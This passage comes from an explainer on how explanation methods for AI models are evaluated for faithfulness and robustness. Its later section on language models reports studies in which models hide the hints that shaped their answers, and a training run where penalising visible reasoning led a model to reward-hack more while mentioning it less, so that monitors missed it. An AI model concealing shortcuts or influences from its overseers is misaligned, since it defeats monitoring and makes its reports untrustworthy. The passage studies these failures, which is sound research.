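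Comparisons with human annotations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model identifies a cow by the grass around it, a heatmap that highlights the grass is faithful but scores badly. Choosing the method whose heatmaps overlap most with the annotations would favour methods that hide such faults.

### Synthetic data and models with known workings

Synthetic data can support a claim about faithfulness if researchers generate them so that each label has only one possible reason. Dembinsky and colleagues describe several designs. In one dataset, an artificial flower's label depends on a feature such as its petals. In another, the label depends on which small shapes lie inside a larger one. Other researchers arrange several photographs in a grid so that the evidence for a class lies in a known tile. Others add a trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the model change its answer.

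Such data can also make other tests more reliable, because an evaluator who generates the images can remove a whole part of an object without leaving a grey patch. Dembinsky and colleagues say that FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images by Hesse and colleagues (2023), reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs in this way.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) places tetrominoes, the four-cell shapes from the game Tetris, in images and treats their location as the correct answer. It focuses on false positives, meaning importance that a method assigns outside the shape. This is sensible because a network may need only the cells in which two shapes differ to tell them apart, so a faithful heatmap might mark just one of the four cells. Counting false positives avoids the penalty that this heatmap would get from a metric requiring the whole shape to be marked.

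A *white-box check* replaces the model with one whose workings are known, such as a linear formula, a decision tree or a small network with weights set by hand. Dembinsky and colleagues found 12 sources for it. For example, the model f has weights (3, 2, 0), and the mean squared errors of attributions A, B and C against these weights are 0, 4.67 and 2.67.

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as the right answer. In the earlier example, the weights of f are (3, 2, 0), but at (1, 2, 1) the features contribute (3, 4, 0) to the output. If the evaluator compares a method that reports gradients and one that reports contributions with the same answer, one will look wrong even though both describe f correctly.

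### Does an accurate model use the intended reason?

Comparing an explanation with a dataset's built-in answer assumes that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended reason. Dembinsky and colleagues state this assumption, which white-box checks avoid. The earlier models f and g = 3a + 2c are a counterexample, since both predict perfectly when *b* always equals *c*.

A common precaution, which Dembinsky and colleagues attribute to Fan and colleagues (2022), is to score only inputs for which the model is correct and confident. This excludes cases in which the model has clearly failed to learn the task, but not cases in which it is right for another reason, so both f and g would pass.

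A better precaution is to generate data in which the intended feature varies independently of everything else. If *b* and *c* differed in half the training cases, a model that used *c* would make errors, and the evaluator would see them in its accuracy. Yona and Greenfeld's task with digits and added shapes does this, because knowing the digit doesn't help the model name the shape. The evaluator can also check individual inputs. If removing a trigger restores the model's original answer, the changed answer depended on the trigger, whatever else the model had learned.

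These precautions work best for simple tasks, which limits what the results show. A method that finds a coloured patch in an artificial image may still fail on a chest X-ray, where the evidence is faint and spread out. Failure is more informative than success, because if a method cannot recover the reason when there is only one, users need good grounds for trusting it where there may be many.

### Suppressor variables

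People who agree on what a model computes may still disagree about which features an explanation should highlight. They disagree most sharply about *suppressor variables*, features that improve a prediction although they have no statistical relation to what is being predicted.

*XAI-TRIS* gives the example of a background that shows the general lighting of a photograph. Suppose a model has to estimate how bright an object is. The pixels of the object record its own brightness plus twice the lighting, and the pixels of the background record only the lighting:

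object pixels = brightness + 2 × lighting

background pixels = lighting

The best model is therefore

estimate = object pixels − 2 × background pixels

The lighting cancels out and the estimate is exact. The background alone gives no information about the object's brightness, because brightness and lighting are independent. But without the background, the model could not correct for the lighting. If brightness and lighting vary equally, the object pixels alone explain only 20% of the variation in brightness.

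A gradient explanation gives the object pixels a weight of 1 and the background pixels, which act as the suppressor, a weight of −2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature problem of this kind and warns that people may take the suppressor to be twice as important as the feature that carries the information. It finds that several popular methods give suppressors some importance whenever the features are correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on synthetic data and counted such importance as an error.

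The objection is that people told a feature is important assume it is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes what can go wrong if it isn't. An expert may reject a sound model because it appears to rely on something irrelevant. A counterfactual may recommend changing the suppressor, which would alter the prediction but not the outcome, just as repainting the background would not make the object brighter. A method that cannot distinguish suppressors from features related to the outcome also cannot help identify confounders, which influence both the inputs and the outcome.

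The model does use the background, so an explanation of the model should include it. If someone photographed the object against a black cloth, the estimate would be wrong, and an explanation that gave the background zero importance would not reveal this risk. Such an explanation is unfaithful by the definition used here.

The reply is correct about what drives the output, and the objection is correct about what a reader may infer from it. A faithful attribution to the background explains the model, not the world, and is harmful only if the reader takes it as a fact about the object.

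Which of two attributions scores better can depend on the standard used. Suppose the object pixels read 7 and the background 1, so the estimate is 5. Setting the background to 0 raises the estimate to 7. The attribution (1, −2) predicts this change exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The attribution (1, 0), which gives no importance to the background, a suppressor, predicts no change, so its infidelity is 2² = 4. A benchmark that counts importance given to suppressors as an error would rank (1, 0) higher.

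VXAI does not separate these standards. Dembinsky and colleagues list the synthetic benchmark by Wilming and colleagues (2022), which treats suppressors as unimportant, alongside datasets meant to measure faithfulness. The benchmark's data have the single built-in reason that Dembinsky and colleagues require, but that reason concerns how the features relate to the outcome. It does not include the suppressor, which the best possible model needs.

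## How is the robustness of explanations measured?

Robustness tests compare explanations with each other, rather than with the model or a known answer as in the tests described so far. The explanations compared are either for similar inputs or models, to measure continuity, or from repeated runs, to measure consistency.

### How much does the explanation change?

Let e(x) be the attribution for an input *x*, and x′ a similar input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the worst case:

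local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and a lower score means a more stable explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

maximum sensitivity = max over x′ within distance r of x of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

*Average sensitivity* uses the mean change instead of the largest, so it reflects what a user would typically see rather than the worst case.

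The Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity can differ greatly. Suppose a model outputs the larger of *a* and *b*. Its gradient is (1, 0) when *a* is larger and (0, 1) when *b* is larger, and the distance between these gradients is 1.41. For two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the boundary where *a* equals *b*, the Lipschitz ratio is about 1,414. It grows without limit as the inputs move closer together, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1.41. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, contain many such abrupt changes in gradient, and Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly for this reason.

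### Choosing neighbours and a measure of similarity

The score depends on which inputs count as similar. For the model that outputs the larger feature, the input (1, 0.95) is about 0.035 away from the boundary where the model switches features. If similar inputs are those within a radius of 0.01, the gradient never changes and both measures give a perfect 0. With a radius of 0.1, maximum sensitivity is 1.41 and the Lipschitz estimate is 40. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the scores only to compare methods.

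Nobody can check every neighbour, so the result also depends on the search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, because they are slow. They found that methods that alter inputs, including LIME and SHAP, were less stable than gradient methods. The shorter search may have understated this difference, since it was less likely to find the worst neighbour. But LIME and SHAP also vary randomly from run to run, and dividing that variation by a small distance between inputs gives a large ratio. The continuity score of a method that varies in this way therefore partly measures inconsistency between runs.

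Small numerical changes make little sense for categories such as the type of a criminal charge. For a dataset of defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore chose neighbours from about 600 real test records. This keeps the neighbours realistic, but in a small dataset the nearest one may not be very similar to the original record. Many metrics also require neighbours to have the same predicted label as the original.

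The choice of similarity measure between explanations matters as much. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two attributions, and rank correlation compares only the order in which they rank the features.

| Change in attribution | Distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) to (6, 4, 0) | 3.61 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.01, 1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1, 1.01) | 0.03 | 1.00 | −1 |

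Doubling every score counts as a large change when measured by distance, but as no change by the other two measures. Distance also makes methods that report small numbers look more stable, since dividing all of a method's attributions by ten makes it look ten times more stable. When features have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order.

### Deserved and undeserved instability

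The squared model used earlier to show how faithfulness and robustness conflict, here written *a*², has the gradient 2*a*. The gradient's local Lipschitz estimate is 2 everywhere because the model itself curves. An explanation method that always returned 4 would get a perfect score of 0, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation scores best on their sensitivity measure.

Instability is a fault only if the explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does, and comparing the model's outputs is not enough to establish this. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, a network labelled two almost indistinguishable photographs of a dog "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient heatmaps looked remarkably different. The heatmaps may have been unreliable, or the network may have reached nearly the same probability in a different way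 for each photograph.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. For debugging, it should probably include everything that influenced the output, even background noise that matters for one image and not the next. For understanding the phenomenon being modelled, they argue that explanations may need to be more stable than the model. This is risky for an auditor, because a stable explanation of an unstable model hides the instability.

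### Taking the model's behaviour into account

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations *should* change where the model's behaviour changes. They measure the proportional change in the explanation and divide it by one of three other changes:

relative input stability = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

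relative representation stability = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖

relative output stability = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here L(x) is the network's internal activations, and h(x) is its raw output scores before the network converts them into a label. Division inside the bars is feature by feature, and x′ must have the same predicted label as *x*. Despite the metrics' names, lower scores mean greater stability.

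The representation version makes the largest allowance for justified changes in an explanation. The score is 1 if the explanation and the activations both change by 50%, but 50 if the activations change by only 1%. In a small network that Agarwal and colleagues trained, some altered inputs kept their predicted class although their activations resembled those of the other class. A metric based only on inputs would penalise an explanation for reflecting this change in activations.

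None of the three versions penalises an explanation for staying the same when it should change. The next table shows scores for the gradient and the constant explanation for the model a² at *a* = 1, with changes of up to 0.1. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Metric | Gradient, 2*a* | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.1 | 0 |
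| Relative input stability | 1 | 0 |
| Relative output stability | 0.53 | 0 |
| Infidelity (changes of ±0.1) | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

An explanation that is the same for every input gets the best score on every robustness metric and scores poorly only on infidelity, a faithfulness metric. A robustness score is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods that are about equally faithful.

Using proportional changes also creates problems. Attribution A in the running example gives *c* a score of 0, so calculating a proportional change in that score means dividing by zero. For scores near zero, even a tiny change counts as large, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 is 100%. The output version also depends on the scale of the model's raw scores. Multiplying them all by ten makes the gradient look ten times more stable, even though every predicted label and every proportional change in the gradient stays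 the same.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a random baseline on three tabular datasets, using 100 inputs from each and 50 altered copies of each input. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the stability measure, outperforming the other methods by 12.7% on average.

### When smoothing improves faithfulness too

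Stability and faithfulness do not always conflict. Suppose a model's output is *a* + 0.01 sin(1000*a*), which is a straight line with a tiny, fast ripple. The gradient swings between −9 and 11, but raising *a* by 0.1 always raises the output by roughly 0.1. At *a* = 0 the gradient is 11, which would predict a rise of 1.1. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs gives about 1, which is steadier and a better guide to changes of this size.

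Yeh and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradients as SmoothGrad does reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high for some input nearby. However, on photographs from ImageNet, the method they had designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest maximum sensitivity (1.33), which shows that an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

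*Local Additive Feature Attribution* places the real conflict between faithfulness at a point and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. The gradient of the rippled line is exactly right for an infinitesimal change, while the average is right for a larger one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that a SmoothGrad explanation can change no faster than the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise, so doubling the spread halves the limit. This guarantees stability but not faithfulness, since a wide enough average can smooth away behaviour that matters.

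### Repeated runs and different settings

Some methods, such as LIME, give different explanations for the same input because they use random samples. To measure consistency, an evaluator runs the method M more times with different random seeds and averages the similarity to the first explanation:

repeatability = (1/M) Σ sim(e, eₘ)

Other researchers count how often the repeated explanations are identical. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use no random numbers, so they score perfectly whether or not they are faithful. Fixing the seed would give LIME a perfect score too, but its explanation would still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed.

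Dembinsky and colleagues also place sensitivity to a method's settings under consistency, but such sensitivity is not always a fault. For example, a method might explain the model a³ at *a* = 1 by drawing a straight line through its outputs at 1 − h and 1 + h, where h is a setting. The slope is 3 + h², which is 3.01 for h = 0.1 and 4 for h = 1. Each slope correctly describes the model over its own range.

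The number of samples is different, because taking more simply reduces random error. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure whether this error is small enough to trust the order of the features. They run a method many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and compare pairs of distributions:

separation = 1 − (shared area / combined area)

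Separation ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the scores of *a* and *b* follow bell curves with means of 3 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, their separation is 0.81, below the 0.9 that Conti and colleagues require. Halving the standard deviations, which usually takes about four times as many samples, raises the separation to 0.98. A method's score is the number of features at the top of its ranking that all meet the threshold.

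Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, with the same number of samples for both. For a random forest model, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run on two of the datasets, and LIME never scored as well on those. On the other two, LIME matched or beat SHAP on 36% of the inputs in a heart disease dataset and 16% in a dataset of mobile phones. Conti and colleagues point out that enough sampling eventually makes SHAP almost deterministic, so the comparison applies to particular settings. They also note that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect score.

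An explanation can identify a group of important features more reliably than it ranks the features within that group. In a dataset on customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were clearly separated for only about 30%. Listing six features without ranking them would therefore have been more reliable for this dataset than naming the top four.

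### How methods compare in recent tests

Pereira and colleagues show that a robustness ranking can be misleading on its own. They divided their results for 32 datasets into 20 groups by model accuracy and by whether all the models had classified the input correctly. LIME had the best mean maximum sensitivity in all 20 groups but the worst mean faithfulness in 19. For correctly classified inputs and models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90% to 95%, maximum sensitivity, where lower is better, was 0.17 for LIME and 2.59 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP. Their faithfulness scores were 0.13 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Some of the published maximum sensitivities are lower than the matching average sensitivities, which is impossible if both come from the same altered inputs. Small differences in sensitivity are therefore unreliable, but LIME's lead over Kernel SHAP is much larger.

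Schiller and colleagues measured both the continuity and the consistency of attributions of a model's uncertainty. The table gives their results for a wine-quality dataset, using one of their two methods of estimating uncertainty.

| Method | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Repeatability (cosine) | Repeatability (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 24.1 | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25.9 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
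| Gradient × input | 26.2 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.964 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 0.947 | 0.128 |

SHAP was the best method for continuity but the worst at reproducing its own feature ranking. Its entropy was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for the dataset's 11 features, so it gave all the features nearly equal importance. Small random differences could then reorder them completely while hardly affecting cosine similarity. SHAP was far more repeatable in the tests by Conti and colleagues, which explained predictions instead of uncertainty and used large samples, so its consistency varies with how it is used.

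Schiller and colleagues traced the high averages for relative input stability to a few extreme inputs and concluded that the mean summarizes this metric poorly. Reporting the median and the worst cases would be more informative.

### Deliberate manipulation

Random changes may not reveal weaknesses that somebody could exploit. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) altered images too slightly for people to notice, but this changed the heatmaps substantially while the predicted labels stayed the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) could make a heatmap resemble an unrelated picture of their choice. They attributed this to the model's curvature, which lets the gradient change sharply while the output barely changes. Heo and colleagues (2019) changed the model's weights instead of the images, and produced misleading heatmaps across many images with little loss of accuracy.

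The bank example shows how changing the weights can work. If *b* always equals *c* in real applications, then for any number *k* the model

3a + (2 + k)b − kc

gives every real applicant the same score as f. Its gradient is (3, 2 + k, −k), so the bank can choose *k* to make *b* look as important or unimportant as it likes. With *k* = −2, it is the earlier model g, which ignores *b*. Anders and colleagues (2020) showed that such models exist for classifiers in general. Their remedy is to keep only the part of an explanation that concerns changes found in real data. Here, that means raising *b* and *c* together, which adds 2 to the output for each unit whatever *k* is.

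VXAI counts resilience to both kinds of manipulation as continuity. This is questionable for altered weights, because a method that returned (3, 2, 0) for both f and g would pass a resilience test by misdescribing g. In randomisation tests, evaluators would count the same lack of response as a failure. Randomisation changes the model's outputs on real data, but this manipulation does not, so whether the explanation should change here depends on whether it is supposed to cover inputs unlike the real data.

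Dembinsky and colleagues describe a metric by Chen and colleagues (2022) that inserts distracting phrases into text and counts how often the explanation includes them. If a phrase influenced the model, a faithful explanation should include it, so the evaluator also needs to check whether inserting the phrase changed the output.

Some newer work defines stability in terms of the model's predictions. Conti and colleagues describe an approach by Xue and colleagues (2023) in which an explanation selects a set of features and is stable if adding others does not change the prediction. If the bank again requires a score of 4, selecting only *a* for the applicant (1, 1, 1) gives a rejection that adding *b* reverses, so the explanation is unstable. Selecting *a* and *b* gives an approval that adding *c* does not change, so that explanation is stable. A constant explanation can no longer pass just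 by staying the same. However, an explanation that selects every feature always passes, so the requirement also needs a limit on the explanation's size.

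## Do the categories hold for explanations of and by language models?

The tests described so far mostly evaluate numerical explanations, such as the scores in a heatmap. Far fewer tests are available for explanations written as sentences. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of metrics with published uses for natural-language explanations, and none exclusive to them. One group compares explanations of similar inputs, and the other compares an explanation with a known answer, which for text is often a reason a person wrote.

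The gap is clearest for faithfulness tests that change the input. VXAI marks none of its five Level III groups that at least partly address faithfulness as suitable for language, or even as possibly adaptable to it. Yet researchers published such a test for language in 2023, well before the review's last search.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) described the test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. It has four steps:

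1. Record the model's answer to an input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes.
4. Check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

Suppose a language model approves a loan application from a nurse. When an evaluator inserts "part-time" before "nurse", the model rejects the application and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. The inserted word changed the decision, so the explanation left out a cause.

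The test detects omissions but not false additions, so an explanation that repeated the whole application would always pass. The test can also be too strict. The explanation "The income may be too low" does not contain the word "part-time", but it may correctly describe why that word mattered. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second test, which builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer.

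Later researchers added hints to the prompts. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or told them which answer the user favoured. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

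Omissions also occur without planted hints. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, separately asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests a hidden preference for "yes" or "no" that did not appear in the arguments. The rate of such answers was as high as 13% among production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

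The same Claude model therefore looks unfaithful about 75% of the time in one test and almost never in the other, partly because the two scores have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases in which the hint demonstrably changed the answer, while the paired questions include many in which no bias affected the answer. Neither score measures how often the model's explanations are unfaithful overall.

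*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that random insertions produce text unlike natural inputs, a complaint researchers also make about greyed-out image patches. It also describes a "vanishing signal problem" that makes earlier metrics unsuitable for the most advanced models. A capable model should rarely change its answer because of a randomly inserted adjective, and this kind of test has something to score only when the answer changes.

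### Penalising what the reasoning discloses

Training can change how much a model's reasoning discloses. Google published an example in October 2026 with its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

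Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

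If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

That word count is a Level I metric because it uses only the text. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentions is a Level II metric because the evaluator must also look for shortcuts in the model's solutions. This share fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, which correctly shows that the reasoning had become less complete. This is also a case of Goodhart's law, although the penalty targeted the shortcuts rather than a metric of explanation quality.

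An earlier OpenAI experiment had a similar outcome. Naru News reports that penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but did not end it, and the model stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning. Without such a penalty, incomplete reasoning can still be very useful. In another part of OpenAI's research, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%.

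### Editing the reasoning

Written reasoning, unlike a heatmap, can help to produce the answer, so an evaluator can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *Fragile Thoughts* with 13 models on mathematics problems, although they were studying robustness rather than faithfulness. Inserting a calculation error reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. Adding unnecessary steps reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6%.

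If the answer follows from the inserted error, the model evidently used that step. If the answer stays correct, the model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Larger models' resistance to inserted errors is therefore not evidence that their reasoning is less faithful. An evaluator could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the text after the error corrects it.

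This test does not fit neatly into VXAI's levels, which treat the explanation as separate from the input. Reasoning written before an answer is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so editing that reasoning resembles changing the input (Level III). The test does not apply to a justification written after the answer, because the justification cannot have influenced the answer.

### Consistency between an answer and its explanation

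*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) proposed a metric called CC-SHAP. The evaluator uses SHAP to calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and how much it contributed to the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, where 1 is best. The metric does not require an inserted word to change the answer.

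Suppose the applicant's income, debts and postcode contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a rejection, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The similarity is

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.46 = 0.46

The low score suggests that the model drew on different information when it justified the decision than when it made it.

However, CC-SHAP does not account for what the explanation claims. "We rejected you because of your postcode" and "Your postcode played no part" contradict each other, but both might depend heavily on the postcode and get similar scores. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) therefore describes CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency.

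Parcalabescu and Frank make the same objection to earlier tests, including insertion tests, because these only compare a model's outputs with one another. The objection goes too far when a model fails an insertion test. If adding one word reverses a decision, the word affected the model's behaviour, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. The objection is more convincing when a model passes, because an explanation can mention the word and still be wrong about everything else.

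Some scores have even less connection to the model's decision. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a faithfulness metric called LExT. One part of it generates five questions from an explanation and asks the model whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. The explanation "We rejected the application because the applicant's surname has six letters" would easily contain enough information to answer questions generated from it. The model only reads the explanation in this test, so a high score is no evidence of how it reached its decision.

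*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. One reason it gives for doubting these explanations is that a model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. If so, the explanation may accompany a different answer from the one the model would otherwise have given. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's answers with and without the request.

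### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

Another approach is to test *simulatability*, which is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other outputs. If a bank's model rejects an applicant "because the income is too low", a reader should expect approval at a higher income and another rejection if only the postcode changes. The evaluator can then run the model on both altered applications to check these predictions.

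Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark of this kind around Crafter, a survival game. They trained three game-playing programs with different preferences. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Language models then explained the programs' choices in 41 scenarios, and the researchers scored each explanation in four steps:

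1. A second language model reads the explanation and picks out five claims that imply how the program should act in slightly different situations.
2. For each claim, it writes a change to the situation and the action that the explanation predicts.
3. The evaluator makes the change and runs the game-playing program.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match what the program does.

The second language model writes the predictions but does not judge them, so an explanation does not score higher just because it sounds right. The table compares several ways of producing explanations.

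| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of outputs from several explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, following a fixed procedure | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, after rereading and revising its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

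FAX, the researchers' method, splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the situation and running the program. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. Rereading the draft without testing it hardly helped. Every explanation that a language model wrote was almost perfectly fluent, no matter how unfaithful it was.

FAX has an advantage because it checks claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them. An explanation that reports the results of some changes should be good for predicting the results of similar ones. This is less circular than optimising a distance formula, since the predictions concern what the program does. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a competing method with the same number of extra runs, not targeted at particular claims.

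They also point out that each explanation's test is built from its own claims. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may therefore have an easier test than one that describes a broader strategy. Using a fixed set of situations would avoid this, but the set might not include anything the explanation covers.

A good score can also come from general knowledge. On three familiar tabular datasets, the evaluator predicted only whether a change would raise or lower a classifier's probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Explanations from a language model without tools scored 0.74, more than FAX's 0.70. For example, one can guess that higher glucose will raise a diabetes classifier's prediction without examining the classifier. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or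 0.60 according to its table, while FAX scored 0.71.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* controls for how well the reader predicts without the explanation, using a metric called Normalized Simulatability Gain. In its example, a language model assesses two patients of different ages for heart disease and gives different answers, which indicates that age was decisive. A second model is given the first answer and predicts the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The test uses realistic cases, unlike tests with inserted words.

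The control is needed to tell how much an explanation helps. If a reader correctly predicts 70% of answers without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. If the reader already predicted 79% without it, the explanation has not improved accuracy.

The models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour. They consistently did so better than explanations by other models that had behaved in the same way on the question, even when those models were stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as a sign that models have some privileged access to how they decide, which conflicts with the doubts in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The result does not settle the matter, since a model's explanation might predict its behaviour only because both reflect the same habits and assumptions. It is also consistent with the hint tests, because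 an explanation can be a good guide to ordinary cases and still omit an influence that would undermine the answer.

### Faithful to the model, or to another explanation?

Language models also put existing explanations into words. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, start with a table of SHAP values for a prediction and have a language model turn the four most important features into a short narrative. Another language model extracts what the narrative claims about each feature, and a simple program compares three things with the table:

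- **Rank:** whether the narrative puts the features in the right order of importance.
- **Sign:** whether it correctly describes each feature as raising or lowering the prediction.
- **Value:** whether it gives the feature's own value correctly, if it gives one at all.

In an example about a student, the narrative gave the value for going out as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the ranks of two features. The system sends such errors back to the writer to correct. With the best combination of model and design, three rounds of correction reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%.

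"Unfaithful" here means that a narrative does not match the SHAP table. This kind of evaluation assumes that the table is faithful to the model. If the table contained attribution B from the running example, (1, 1, 3), a narrative that named *c* as the most important feature would match the table and pass, even though the model ignores *c*. The comparison does not use the model, so the metric is context-free despite its name.

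Unlike a fixed template, a language model can introduce its own errors when it turns SHAP values into a narrative, so an evaluator needs to score the values and the narrative separately. The narrative score is less independent if the system has already used the same check to correct the text.

He and Martens separately assess *coherence*, by which they mean grammar, fluency and logical flow. The Co-12 uses the term differently, and none of VXAI's seven qualities covers coherence in this sense. Judging whether a narrative's assumptions are plausible is harder. He and Martens report that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but found it ineffective for assumptions inside full paragraphs.

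### Where the tests fall

The table places the tests for text according to VXAI's definitions.

| Test | Level | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word or hint | III | The explanation does not omit that influence |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | II | The reasoning discloses known shortcuts |
| Edited reasoning | III, if the reasoning counts as input | The answer depends on the reasoning |
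| CC-SHAP | III | The answer and explanation draw on the same inputs |
| Questions generated from the explanation | I | The explanation is self-contained |
| Simulatability | III | The explanation's predictions about the model are correct |
| Narrative compared with SHAP table | I | The wording matches the table |

Most of them belong at Level III, where VXAI has no faithfulness group for language. The levels work reasonably well, so the gap is mainly in VXAI's list of metrics. The levels also help identify Level I tests that are called faithfulness tests.

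### Neurons, sparse features and circuits

Other explanations describe parts of a language model rather than one of its answers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation at each word and wrote a short description, such as "words about money". It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on other text. The score was essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

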